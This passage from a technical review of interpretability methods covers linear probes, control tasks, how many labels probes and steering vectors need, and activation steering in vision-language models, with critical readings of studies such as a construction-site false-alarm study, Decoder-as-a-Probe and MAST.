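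A probe can also read information that was already in the input, even if the network has done nothing useful with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested this by probing BERT, an older language model, for whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of the network with random weights. Presumably the words already reveal much of the sentiment, and the random layers preserve it. A vision encoder with random weights might likewise preserve much of the information about where a patch is, so it would be a useful control for probes of location.

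Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Most of the test words also occur in the training data, so a probe can do well on this task, but only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

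| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. Limiting the neural network's size, training it on fewer examples and penalising large weights could all make it more selective with little loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, didn't reliably make it more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4).

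Control tasks and shuffled labels test different things. If a researcher shuffles labels across images and the split is sound, a probe of any size should score at chance on held-out images. A control task uses the same rule in training and testing, so a probe with enough capacity can learn it. For images of coloured shapes, a researcher could assign each combination of colour and shape a fixed random label. A probe that learned these labels as easily as the real task might be recognising particular objects.

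*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's tag. The criticism is fair when selectivity is used to measure how much information the states contain, but it matters less when comparing how easily different probes memorise.

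### A study of false alarms on construction sites

Zhou (2026) applied many of these safeguards in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, a study of why VLMs wrongly warn that workers are in danger from excavators. Zhou removed the workers from photos of construction sites, then pasted the same worker into each scene twice, once near the excavator and once well away from it at about the same height in the image. Manual screening left 355 pairs (710 images). The scene, the machine and the worker's appearance are the same within each pair, so none of them indicates whether the worker is near or far.

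Zhou averaged the hidden states over all tokens at each layer and trained regularised logistic probes on these averages to tell near from far. The cross-validation had five folds, with both images of each pair in the same fold. The table compares the probes with the models' own answers.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Near images the model called hazardous | 84.5% | 100% |
| Far images the model called hazardous | 74.1% | 100% |
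| AUC of the model's hazard score | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Zhou used the same images to choose Qwen's best layer, layer 21, and to measure its AUC. This hardly matters with so many images, because if there were no signal, the highest AUC among the 61 parts of Qwen that Zhou probed would average only about 0.55.

The presence of a worker affected the answers more than the worker's position. Without a worker, Qwen called only 11% of the scenes hazardous. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's hazard score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker close to it. Zhou concludes that the models encode the distance but answer mainly from a learned association between workers, excavators and danger.

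However, the probe for distance did not work on ordinary photos. On 140 unedited images, half of which showed a worker within an excavator's operating radius, its AUC was 0.521. It may have learned something specific to the edited scenes. For example, the original placement rule put the far worker as far from the excavator as possible, so workers labelled "far" may often have been near the edge of the picture. The ordinary photos were also harder, with several workers, varied viewpoints and labels based on human judgement of the operating radius. The probes for workers and excavators detected them in 96% and 100% of these photos, but every photo contained both, so a probe that always output "yes" would have scored 100%.

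Zhou also kept the data for choosing interventions separate from the data for testing them. The steering direction was the average state for far images that Qwen called hazardous minus the average for those it called safe. Zhou chose the layer and strength on 25 pairs and tested on the other 330. Subtracting the direction increased the share of far images that Qwen correctly called safe by 0.3 percentage points, or one image.

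The small number of examples also weakens this null result. At the image resolution used for steering, Qwen labeled only about 77 of the 355 far images safe, so the average for that group is noisy. The 25 pairs are also a small set for choosing among eight layers and several strengths. Steering with a better estimate of the direction might have had more effect.

A search through Qwen's 784 attention heads shows how much the choice of data can matter. Removing the first group of heads Zhou found raised the share of far images called safe by 14.9 points, but it also raised the share of real hazards missed by 10.1 points. Zhou had selected and tested these heads on overlapping sets of images. Zhou then ran a new search with separate data and a different way of scoring heads. Removing the heads from this search lowered the share of far images called safe by 5.6 points.

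Zhou's most effective intervention steered Qwen along another direction only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away. At the highest strength, Qwen correctly called 58% of far images safe and still flagged 78% of near ones. When Zhou instead raised the threshold for a hazard answer until Qwen flagged the same share of near images, it correctly called only 36% of far images safe. This comparison is important because anything that makes hazard answers less likely will reduce false alarms. When steering did not depend on the probe, it did little or no better than changing the threshold. In InternVL, steering did not change any answers at any strength.

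Steering did improve Qwen's accuracy, but the probe supplied the information about distance from outside the model's normal computation. Using the probe's prediction as the answer gave an average accuracy of 75% over near and far images, compared with 67.5% for the steered model.

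## How many labels are enough

In the worked example with equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions, a probe fitted on 60 labelled examples classified only 68% of new ones correctly. Real probes often do better with equally few labels, but most of these measurements come from text-only language models and may not carry over to images. Photos with the same label can differ in lighting, viewpoint, background and object size, and a probe may need more labels to average out this variation.

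Several of these studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called AUC. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A handful of positives and many negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied text-only models with few positive examples and many negative ones. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect spam emails and on Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives plus a large set of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the AUC, averaged over the five best probe designs.

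| Test | 1 to 10 positives | 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Spam text messages (probe trained on emails) | +0.012 | −0.011 |

The "handful" in the title therefore refers only to the positives. The extra negatives helped when there were very few positives, but they made little difference with 50 or more and gave no clear benefit on a different kind of message.

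The gain from adding negatives is limited, probably because they reduce the noise in only one of the two averages. If each example has a noise variance of 1 in every dimension, the difference between the average of p positives and the average of q negatives has a noise variance of 1/p + 1/q. This is 0.4 with five of each, and about 0.2 with five positives and 1,750 negatives, the same as with ten of each. For a difference of means, unlimited negatives therefore reduce the noise no more than doubling the balanced set would. A fitted probe might gain more, because fitting also uses the negatives to estimate which directions are noisy.

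Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model could answer correctly. This filter makes sense for detecting dishonesty, but it probably makes the task easier. A researcher studying why a VLM gives wrong answers can't use the same filter.

They also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Increasing the number of positives ten or twenty times worked less well, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. Artificial images carry a similar risk. For example, Zhou's probe for the distance between workers and excavators was trained on edited photos and failed on ordinary ones.

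### One kind of example may not cover another

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures how a probe's score grows with the size of its training set. Each probe used activations from Google's Gemma-3-27B to detect one of three things in a conversation: a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm someone, or a reply that follows the user's instruction. Four other language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty tested each probe on four to six separate sets of conversations.

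The three needed very different amounts of data. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of the high-stakes probes by at most 0.024, but it lowered that of one instruction probe by 0.208 (from 0.932 to 0.724). Two of the four instruction probes were still improving at 590 examples.

To find out why, Checkervarty treated each test set as one kind of conversation and trained probes on one kind at a time. For example, one kind of instruction failure is refusing a harmless request, and another is repeating an old answer after the user supplies a new document. The table shows the results for generated conversations. "Half the gain" means half the improvement the probe would make with unlimited data of that kind.

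| What the probe detects | AUROC lost from 590 to 80 examples | Examples of the right kind for half the gain | Mixed examples needed per example of the right kind | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.007 to 0.024 | 7 | about 1 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.013 to 0.055 | 7 | about 2 | 0.86 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.076 to 0.208 | 11 | about 5 | 0.80 |

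Within a single kind of failure, all three probes learned about equally fast. The instruction probes needed more data mainly because examples of one kind of failure did little to help them detect another.

Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning a dataset. Suppose there are K kinds, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others. The number of mixed examples that replace one example of the right kind is then roughly

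R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the probe transfers perfectly, T and R are both 1. If it doesn't transfer at all, T is 0.5 and R is K, so every kind needs its own full set of examples. On real conversations, the rule came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets.

The same test would be useful for visual grounding. A probe for the object a question refers to could learn from counting, yes/no or spatial questions. Song and colleagues found that steering vectors derived from spatial questions didn't work well on counting, so labels for one type of question may not be enough for the others.

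Adding training examples of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. When Checkervarty's prompt described the concept but not the kinds of conversation in the tests, the scores of instruction probes trained on data from Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590.

The counts also leave out some labels. Checkervarty used a separate labelled set to decide when to stop training each probe, with 1,908 conversations for high-stakes situations, 404 for instructions and 290 for harmful replies. These came from the same sources as the test conversations. A high-stakes probe "trained on 80 examples" therefore relied on almost 2,000 labels, and the 1,908 extra conversations provided information about the test data that the 80 didn't.

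Tuning a probe's settings doesn't always take so many labels. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to the outputs of frozen image encoders such as CLIP, using only a few labelled images per class. Choosing the method's two settings on small validation sets changed the average accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. This result may not carry over to the hidden states of a language model, which can differ a lot from the outputs of an image encoder.

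### A probe that needed more than 852 examples

Too few labels can also lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a model lacks some information. A good safeguard is a positive control, a second probe for something that the hidden states almost certainly contain. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how much data such a control may need.

In a text-only experiment, Sion gave Gemma-4-31B a written description of a small graph and asked it to pick the better of two starting actions. Sion tested whether the model's hidden state just before the answer contains information about the path it is about to reject. As a control, a probe had to identify the first node on the chosen path from 12 candidates. Sion decided in advance to count the main result only if the control was at least 80% accurate.

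The first attempt reached 39.9%, so Sion treated the failure to detect the rejected path as inconclusive. A follow-up found a better layer, where the control's accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training data:

| Training examples | Accuracy of the control |
|---|---|
| about 218 | 39.4% |
| about 421 | 62.1% |
| about 852 | 75.2% |

With still more data, the control reached 88.6% on new graphs. The probe for the rejected path stayed at 52.1%, and guessing would give 50%. This null result is more informative than the first because the same type of probe could now read something comparable.

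The control task was hard for a probe because the node names were arbitrary, so the probe couldn't learn a single direction for each label. It had to match the model's final state to the states of the candidate names, which takes more weights than an ordinary linear probe has. In an earlier experiment on similar graphs, ordinary linear probes predicted the model's choice of action with 97% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer. Finding the object named in a question is also a matching problem, so it may take more labels than detecting a colour. The 852 examples also weren't fully independent, since each graph appeared in about five versions.

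### How quickly a steering vector settles

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tracked how a steering vector's direction changes as the dataset grows. It used the text-only Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each pair contained the same question twice, once with an answer that matches the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. For most sets, the average difference in activations over 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average over 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised it above 0.95.

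These figures look a little better than they should, because the 100 pairs were a random part of the same 500. If the noise in each pair is independent, the expected cosine between the two averages is about

√[(1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n)]

Here n is the number of pairs in the smaller set, and r is the squared length of the noise in one pair divided by the squared length of the true direction. If the pairs had no direction in common, r would be very large, and 100 pairs would still give a cosine of √(100/500), or about 0.45.

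A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to r ≈ 31. The vector from 100 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.87 with the true direction, and vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.76 with each other. The overlap therefore inflates the cosine somewhat, but 100 pairs still give a fairly good estimate.

This is much better than we would expect from the worked example with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, where r is 2 × 4,096/16 = 512. With that r, 100 pairs would give a cosine of 0.40 with the true direction, and reaching 0.87 would take about 1,650 pairs.

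One plausible reason for the difference is that both halves of a pair contain the same question, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what has nothing to do with the behaviour. By contrast, the two groups in the worked example were unrelated.

The noise in real hidden states may also differ greatly between directions. The error in the average depends on the total noise variance over all dimensions, not on how many dimensions there are. Suppose only 100 of the 4,096 directions had a noise variance of 1 and the rest had almost none. With the two groups still 4 apart, 60 labelled examples would give a cosine of 4/√(16 + 4 × 100/60) ≈ 0.84, and accuracy on new examples would be about 95% instead of 68%. The measured cosines are consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of both.

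The number of pairs needed also depends on the behaviour. Vectors stabilised with fewer pairs when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and those behaviours were also easier to steer. A stable vector isn't always useful, though, because it can still push some answers in the wrong direction.

Bigger datasets may also allow stronger steering. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered the text-only Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and personas. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose. They conclude that 10 examples are enough to find the direction, and that 100 or more reduce noise enough to allow stronger steering.

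That conclusion makes sense, because a stronger push also amplifies any noise left in the vector. But the evidence on strength comes from a single persona and has another possible explanation. Bas and Novak found that the difference between positive and negative states shrank as the dataset grew, as it should when noise averages out. If they didn't rescale the vectors, the same strength setting gave a smaller push with a larger dataset, and part of the increase in the best strength would only compensate for the shorter vector. Their full datasets of 200 examples per behaviour also combined just 10 prompts with 20 questions, so they contain less variety than 200 separately written examples would.

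### Using the language model as the probe

A trained probe has to learn from labels which directions in the image tokens mean "red" or "wooden". The language model inside a VLM has already learned this, since it uses the image tokens to answer questions about colours and materials. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gets the directions from this language model, or decoder. The method, DaP, replaces the decoder with a linear approximation.

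They start with a fixed question, such as "Which word best describes the color of the car?" For that question, the final token's state h is some function f of the image tokens v₁, …, v_N that enter the language model. If the image tokens change slightly, from V to V′, then

f(V′) ≈ f(V) + Σ Jᵢ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ)

Jᵢ is the Jacobian for token i, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row a and column b is the rate at which the a-th number in h changes with the b-th number in vᵢ.

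An object usually covers several tokens, so the researchers simplify. They assume that only the tokens in the object's region M affect the answer, and that each of these |M| tokens contributes equally, so Jᵢ = J/|M|. The sum then depends only on the average of the object's tokens:

v̂ = (1/|M|) Σ vᵢ, for i in M

f(V′) ≈ f(V) + J(v̂′ − v̂)

J describes how h changes when all of the object's tokens shift by the same amount. Because the decoder isn't really linear, J varies from image to image, so the researchers average it over the images they have. They also average v̂ over those images to get v̂₀.

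To read out an answer, they score each word t in the vocabulary with the vector w_t that the model itself uses to score that word:

z_t = w_t · J(v̂ − v̂₀)

This has the same form as an ordinary linear probe, with the vector Jᵀw_t in place of the trained weights. Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

The full approximation also includes a constant b, which is the average of h over the images. The researchers leave it out of the score because it favours some answers regardless of the image. For colour questions, it made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red". They use it only to narrow the vocabulary to the 200 words it favours most (5,000 for object names), so that a question about colour doesn't get the answer "taxi".

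To steer the model from one answer to another, they combine the directions for the two words and change only the object's tokens:

δ = Jᵀ(w_target − w_source)

vᵢ ← vᵢ + α|v̂| δ/|δ|, for i in M

At α = 1, the edit to each token is as long as the object's average token, which is a large push.

Suppose each token is a vector of two numbers, and the directions Jᵀw_t are (2, 1) for "red" and (0, 3) for "blue". If v̂ − v̂₀ is (1, 0.5), "red" scores 2.5 and "blue" scores 1.5. The steering direction δ is (−2, 2). Adding half of it to each of the object's tokens changes v̂ − v̂₀ to (0, 1.5), so "red" scores 1.5 and "blue" scores 4.5.

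In the linear approximation, this edit widens the gap between the two scores more than any other edit of the same length. But the approximation is meant for small changes and the actual edits are large, so only a test on the full model can show whether they work.

### Accuracy with 1 and 16 images

de Senneville and colleagues tested DaP on Qwen3-VL-4B with photos of objects that annotators had labelled with names and attributes. For colour, material, shape, activity and object name, each method used images of the four most common answers and then had to choose among those four on new photos. "16 images" therefore means 16 for each answer, or 64 in total. In the last row, a yes/no question tests one of 570 attributes at a time, with 16 positive and 16 negative images.

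| Task | Trained probe, 16 images | DaP, 1 image | DaP, 16 images | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0% | 69.3% | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Material | 63.6% | 73.5% | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Shape | 51.9% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 74.2% |
| Activity | 80.3% | 82.0% | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| Object name | 86.8% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| Single attributes (yes/no) | 69.6% | 63.6% | 73.7% | 83.0% |

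With one image per answer, DaP beat a trained probe with 16 images per answer on all four types of attribute. The researchers suggest that a trained probe with few labels picks up the most prominent information in the tokens, which is the object's identity. That would explain why the trained probe did much better on names than on colours.

On names, the trained probe was more accurate than both DaP and the model's own answers. DaP approximates the model, so the model's mistakes limit its accuracy. The researchers argue that DaP should match the model's answers, right or wrong, rather than be the best detector. But on names, the trained probe also matched the model's choice more often, 81.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for DaP with 16 images.

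The advantage was less consistent in four other VLMs. With 16 images per answer, DaP scored higher than the trained probe on colour, material and shape in all four, but lower on activity in three. In Ministral 3 8B, it scored 46.0% on activity, compared with 69.5% for the trained probe. DaP was sometimes much less accurate with only one image per answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on names was 42.5% with one image and 76.0% with 16.

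Unlike a trained probe, which would need new labels, DaP can also read answers that none of its images showed, because its matrix J maps the image tokens to the whole vocabulary. With 16 images, it was right 51.2% of the time on colours outside the original four, compared with 72.1% for the model.

### Does steering take 256 times fewer images?

The most striking claim about DaP is that it steers better than other methods with 256 times fewer images. The table shows how often steering at α = 1 made Qwen3-VL-4B give the target answer. "Difference of means" uses the difference between the average tokens of two answers. Image counts are again per answer.

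| Target | Trained probe, 16 images | Trained probe, 256 images | Difference of means, 256 images | DaP, 1 image | DaP, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 26.0% | 57.0% | 39.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Material | 22.5% | 50.7% | 42.3% | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| Shape | 23.3% | 42.8% | 35.0% | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| Activity | 15.4% | 44.2% | 31.7% | 57.2% | 80.3% |
| Object name | 9.7% | 5.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 43.8% |

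The claim holds for the four types of attribute in this model, where DaP with 4 images in total beat both other methods with 1,024. It doesn't hold for names, where DaP with one image per answer was slightly behind the difference of means. In the other four VLMs, DaP with one image per answer beat both methods with 256 per answer in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and attribute type. On names, it did so in only one of the four models. With 16 images per answer, DaP won in all 16 combinations, so "16 times fewer images" would be a safer claim for attributes.

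The comparison used the same steering strength for every method, which favours the direction with the greatest effect for its length. The trained probe with 256 images needed about twice the strength of DaP with one image to have a similar effect on attributes. To compare side effects, the researchers adjusted each method's strength until it succeeded 40% of the time. Steering an attribute then changed the object's name in 8.7% of cases for DaP with 16 images and 10.9% for the trained probe with 256, so with enough labels the probe's direction was almost as precise as DaP's, though weaker.

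The length of DaP's steering vectors can't explain their success. Steering with differences between the model's input vectors for the two words, scaled to the same length as DaP's vectors, succeeded at most 15.3% of the time. DaP's vectors also worked when the researchers reworded the question or asked it in Chinese, so their effect doesn't depend on one prompt.

The results for trained probes are useful because they come from images. Going from 16 to 256 labels per answer roughly doubled or tripled the probes' steering success on attributes, so 16 labels were clearly too few there. On names, success fell from 9.7% to 5.0% even though the trained probe classified names best, which shows that more labels can give a good classifier without giving a good steering vector.

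### Labels that DaP still needs

DaP doesn't need anyone to label an object as red, but the main experiments used other annotations. The researchers cropped each photo around the object's bounding box, averaged the tokens inside the box, and put the object's name into most of the questions. The region they call a mask is a rectangle that can include some background.

Estimating J from all the tokens in each cropped photo, instead of only those inside the box, hardly changed accuracy on attribute types (75.7% compared with 75.5%), but it lowered accuracy on names from 78.7% to 71.6% and on single attributes from 73.7% to 70.6%. These drops understate the need for boxes, because the crops were already centred on the object and left out most of the scene.

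They also replaced the images chosen by label with random ones, which made almost no difference for attribute types but lowered accuracy on single attributes to 66.7%, below the trained probe's 69.6%. A random image rarely shows a given attribute, so someone still has to find positive examples of rare attributes.

Averaging over the box can also hide details. The model recognised laughing people 95.1% of the time, but neither DaP nor a trained probe got above 66%. A face may cover only a few of a person's tokens, so averaging over all of them dilutes the information from the face.

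For visual grounding, the box is the most important of these requirements because it supplies the location a researcher may be trying to find. DaP can also read each image token separately, without a box. But it then makes a prediction for every patch, including a shape for the sky, so the map doesn't show which patches the model relied on.

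## Which layers, tokens and strengths work, and where linear steering fails

DaP changes an object's image tokens before the language model's first layer. The direction for reading a comic in reverse works when applied to the last prompt token, more than halfway through the model. The table compares these with other steering experiments and gives depth as a share of the language model's layers. The last column shows the effect of random vectors unless otherwise noted.

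| Study | Model | Tokens changed | Depth | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, Prakash and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, Gemma-3-4B | All image tokens | 0% | Corrected 29% of held-out errors | 14% |
| de Senneville and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | One object's image tokens | 0% | Produced the target attribute 80% to 86% of the time | At most 15%, with differences between word vectors |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-v1.5, InternVL2, Qwen2-VL | All tokens | 9% to 38% | Raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points | Not tested |
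| Kang and colleagues | 11 VLMs | The word for an object | About 33% to 67% | Swapped 64% of answers | 29.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One or two objects' image tokens | A middle-to-late block covering 54% of the layers | Changed 60% to nearly 100% of answers as intended | Worse on every task |
| Gandikota and Bau | Qwen3-VL-8B | The last prompt token | 56% to 78% | Flipped 97% of answers at the best layer | No effect in other layers |

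The effects are not directly comparable. Making a model give a wrong answer is usually easier than correcting an error, so the low figure in the first row doesn't mean that image tokens are a bad place to steer.

### Why the right token changes with depth

In the usual prompt, information moves from the image tokens to the question tokens and then to the last token. Changing an image token can therefore affect the answer only if later layers still copy information from that token.

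An edit to a word's hidden state can also come too early. If the object's true location reaches the word a few layers later, it competes with the false location added by the edit, which remains because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. This would explain why swapping object words has an effect only in a band of middle layers.

The layers where these windows start and end depend on the question. Deleting the image tokens after layer 12 of 32 hardly affected the coherence of LLaVA-Next's descriptions, but swapping strips of image tokens as late as about layer 24 of 28 still changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers about a square's colour.

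Song and colleagues steered image tokens fairly late, which is only an apparent exception. They put the question before the image, and the mark they wanted to move can be read from the image tokens only after the early layers.

An edit's effect depends on which attention heads it changes, as well as on the layer and token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* took the gaze heads' outputs at the last token from a run with a different image and a question in a different language, and inserted them into the current run. In 82% of cases, the model named the shape from the other image, but in the language of the current question. Inserting the outputs of 16 other heads, from layers 19 to 35, changed the language and kept the shape in 95% of cases. Inserting the outputs of random heads never produced either effect. A vector added to the whole hidden state at that depth could easily disturb both the shape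 and the language.

### Layer numbers and strengths don't transfer between models

Layer 20 is 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B, 56% of the way through Qwen3-VL-8B and 31% of the way through Qwen3-VL-32B. Some researchers also count layers from 0 and others from 1.

Relative depth is easier to compare across models than layer numbers, and the best relative depth can be quite similar within a model family. The reverse-reading direction worked best at 77% of the depth in Qwen3-VL-32B, which is within the range for the 8B version. But the best depth isn't always similar across families. *MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same steering method to two models and found that it worked best at layer 16 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5-7B and at layer 4 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

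The best layer can also differ between tasks in one model. In LLaVA-v1.5, steering at layer 8 raised accuracy on questions about distance by 40 points but lowered it on counting and spatial relations. Steering at layers 11 to 20 improved the average over the four tasks that Chen and colleagues tested.

Steering strengths are even harder to compare, because α multiplies vectors of different lengths. For Gandikota and Bau, α = 1 adds the raw difference between two averages. For Kang and colleagues, α = 1 adds a vector as long as the word's hidden state. Suppose a state has length 100 and the averages for "left" and "right" are 10 apart. Then α = 1 moves the state by 10 on the first scale and by 100 on the second. Papers would be much easier to compare if they reported the length of the edit relative to both the length of the state and the distance between the two averages.

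When researchers added the raw difference at α = 1, the results depended heavily on which token they added it to. Adding it to the last token flipped 97% of answers about comic panels. When Wang and Xu added it to the word for an object, it changed at most about 5% of answers beyond the random baseline. The tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason to try another token before multiplying the vector by five.

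Stronger steering often does more harm than good. Chen and colleagues tested several standard methods that add a fixed vector, using strengths from 0.2 to 5. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy fell quickly at higher strengths, and at each method's best strength it was within 0.4 points of the unsteered model's accuracy.

### Does the layer with the best probe also steer best?

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that probing and steering both work best at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B. The test images showed coloured shapes on a 4 × 4 grid, with seven types of question, such as counting and comparison. Linear probes predicted the question type from the average hidden state at each layer. Accuracy was 34% in the first six layers (chance is 14%), peaked at 99.4% at layer 21, and was still 96.5% in the last third of the model.

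This probe doesn't test visual grounding, because it averages over all the tokens, including the question's own words, and "How many" is enough to identify many counting questions. The late layers also score so close to the peak that the probe gives little reason to prefer layer 21.

To steer the model, Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 21 and selected features that were more active for particular types of question. On the image tokens, each selected feature's contribution to the hidden state was multiplied by a number s:

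h ← h + Σ (s − 1) zⱼfⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activity of feature j and fⱼ is its direction. Doubling the features (s = 2) changed about 11% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.0 points, so it introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. Doubling shuffled sets of features lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

Removing the features (s = 0) changed 57% of the answers. By the formula, removing and doubling them move the state equally far in opposite directions. The large difference between their effects suggests that the model depends on these features but gains little from making them stronger.

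The evidence that layer 21 is the best place to steer is weak. At layer 10, accuracy fell by 16 points even with s = 1, where the formula leaves the hidden state unchanged, so something else in the procedure must have damaged the model. Zhou trained the autoencoder on layer 21, so using it at layer 10 may have replaced the hidden states with poor reconstructions.

Zhou also reports that combining two sets of features lowers accuracy by about 1.7 points, and concludes that the sets interfere with each other. But the combined test halved the features (s = 0.5), while the single-set test doubled them. The loss might instead come from weakening features that the model depends on.

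In other experiments, the best layers for probing and steering partly agree. The states for different comic panels were easiest to tell apart within the range of layers where the reverse-reading direction worked. But in LLaVA-Next, probes still worked in late layers where the effect of steering had faded. In UI-TARS, probes worked best several layers before the layer where patching had its strongest effect.

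Steering can also work in layers where the correct answer is not yet readable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied 12 tasks, such as naming a word's opposite, in six text-only models. The steering vector was the average state after 15 correct examples of the task minus the average after 15 incorrect ones. Adding it worked best in layers 2 to 8. But when Nadaf read the states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, the correct answer became readable only in layers 28 to 32.

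The logit lens finds only information that is already in the form the model uses to choose a word, so a trained probe might have found the answer at an earlier layer. The vector probably encodes the task instead of the answer, and the model then works out the answer in later layers. Steering and the logit lens can therefore peak at distant layers without contradiction. The mismatch was less common than the paper's title might suggest. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed Nadaf's 10% accuracy threshold while the logit lens stayed below it at every layer, and the reverse happened in three.

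A short calculation shows why probing and steering can differ. For a small edit, the score of an answer changes by about

α(g · v)

where g lists how quickly the score changes with each number in the hidden state. A probe's accuracy depends on how well a direction separates the labels, and g doesn't appear anywhere in its training. In the earlier toy model, whose later layers use only the second number, g = (0, 1) is at right angles to the perfectly accurate probe direction (1, 0), so steering along that direction does nothing.

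A probe is a cheap way to find layers worth testing, but researchers should choose the steering layer by its effect on validation examples.

### When one average vector has to serve several tasks

Researchers often build a single steering vector by averaging activation differences over varied examples. Chen and colleagues argue that this fails for visual tasks because the hidden states form separate clusters, each of which needs its own direction. They tested this on CV-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, counting, distance and depth.

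For each of 128 training examples per task, they ran the model once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The difference between the average states over the answer tokens, δ, gave a direction toward the correct answer. The standard method averages all the δs. MAST instead works as follows:

1. Sort each task's examples into five clusters, according to the hidden state just before the answer. Represent each cluster by its most central example, the medoid.
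2. Compute a local direction for each cluster. This combines the medoid's own δ with a smoothed version, which keeps only the eight main directions in which the cluster's δs vary around their average.
3. For a new question, find the three medoids with the most similar states.
4. Add a weighted average of their three local directions to the hidden states at one layer.

The table shows accuracy on the test questions.

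| Method | Relations | Counting | Distance | Depth | LLaVA-v1.5 average | Qwen2-VL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.6% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| Random vector | 59.4% | 49.5% | 27.1% | 73.3% | 52.3% | 77.1% |
| One average vector | 56.2% | 46.7% | 22.9% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 77.4% |
| MAST | 79.0% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 68.0% | 80.8% |

The first four columns are for LLaVA-v1.5. An extended version, MAST-PR, also uses a probe to predict the task and adjusts the local directions accordingly. It raised LLaVA-v1.5's average to 76.1% but lowered its accuracy on depth to 90.4% because the probe often misclassified depth questions as distance questions.

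The gains are large in LLaVA-v1.5, but the cluster-based explanation for them is less certain. Within the distance task, the five medoids' directions had an average cosine of 0.03, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of conflict. But each direction comes from a single example and is very noisy, and noise alone could produce a cosine this low. If all the examples shared one true direction, and the squared length of the noise in each were 31 times that of the true direction, as estimated from the text-only data in the previous section, two examples would have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 31) ≈ 0.03. Comparing the average directions from two halves of the same cluster would help distinguish noise from conflict.

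They also report that 17 directions capture at least 90% of the variation within every cluster, compared with 4,096 dimensions in the hidden state. A cluster has about 26 examples on average, and 26 points can vary in at most 25 directions around their mean, so most of this result follows from the small sample size. Removing the smoothing step based on this result lowered the average only from 68.0% to 67.7%.

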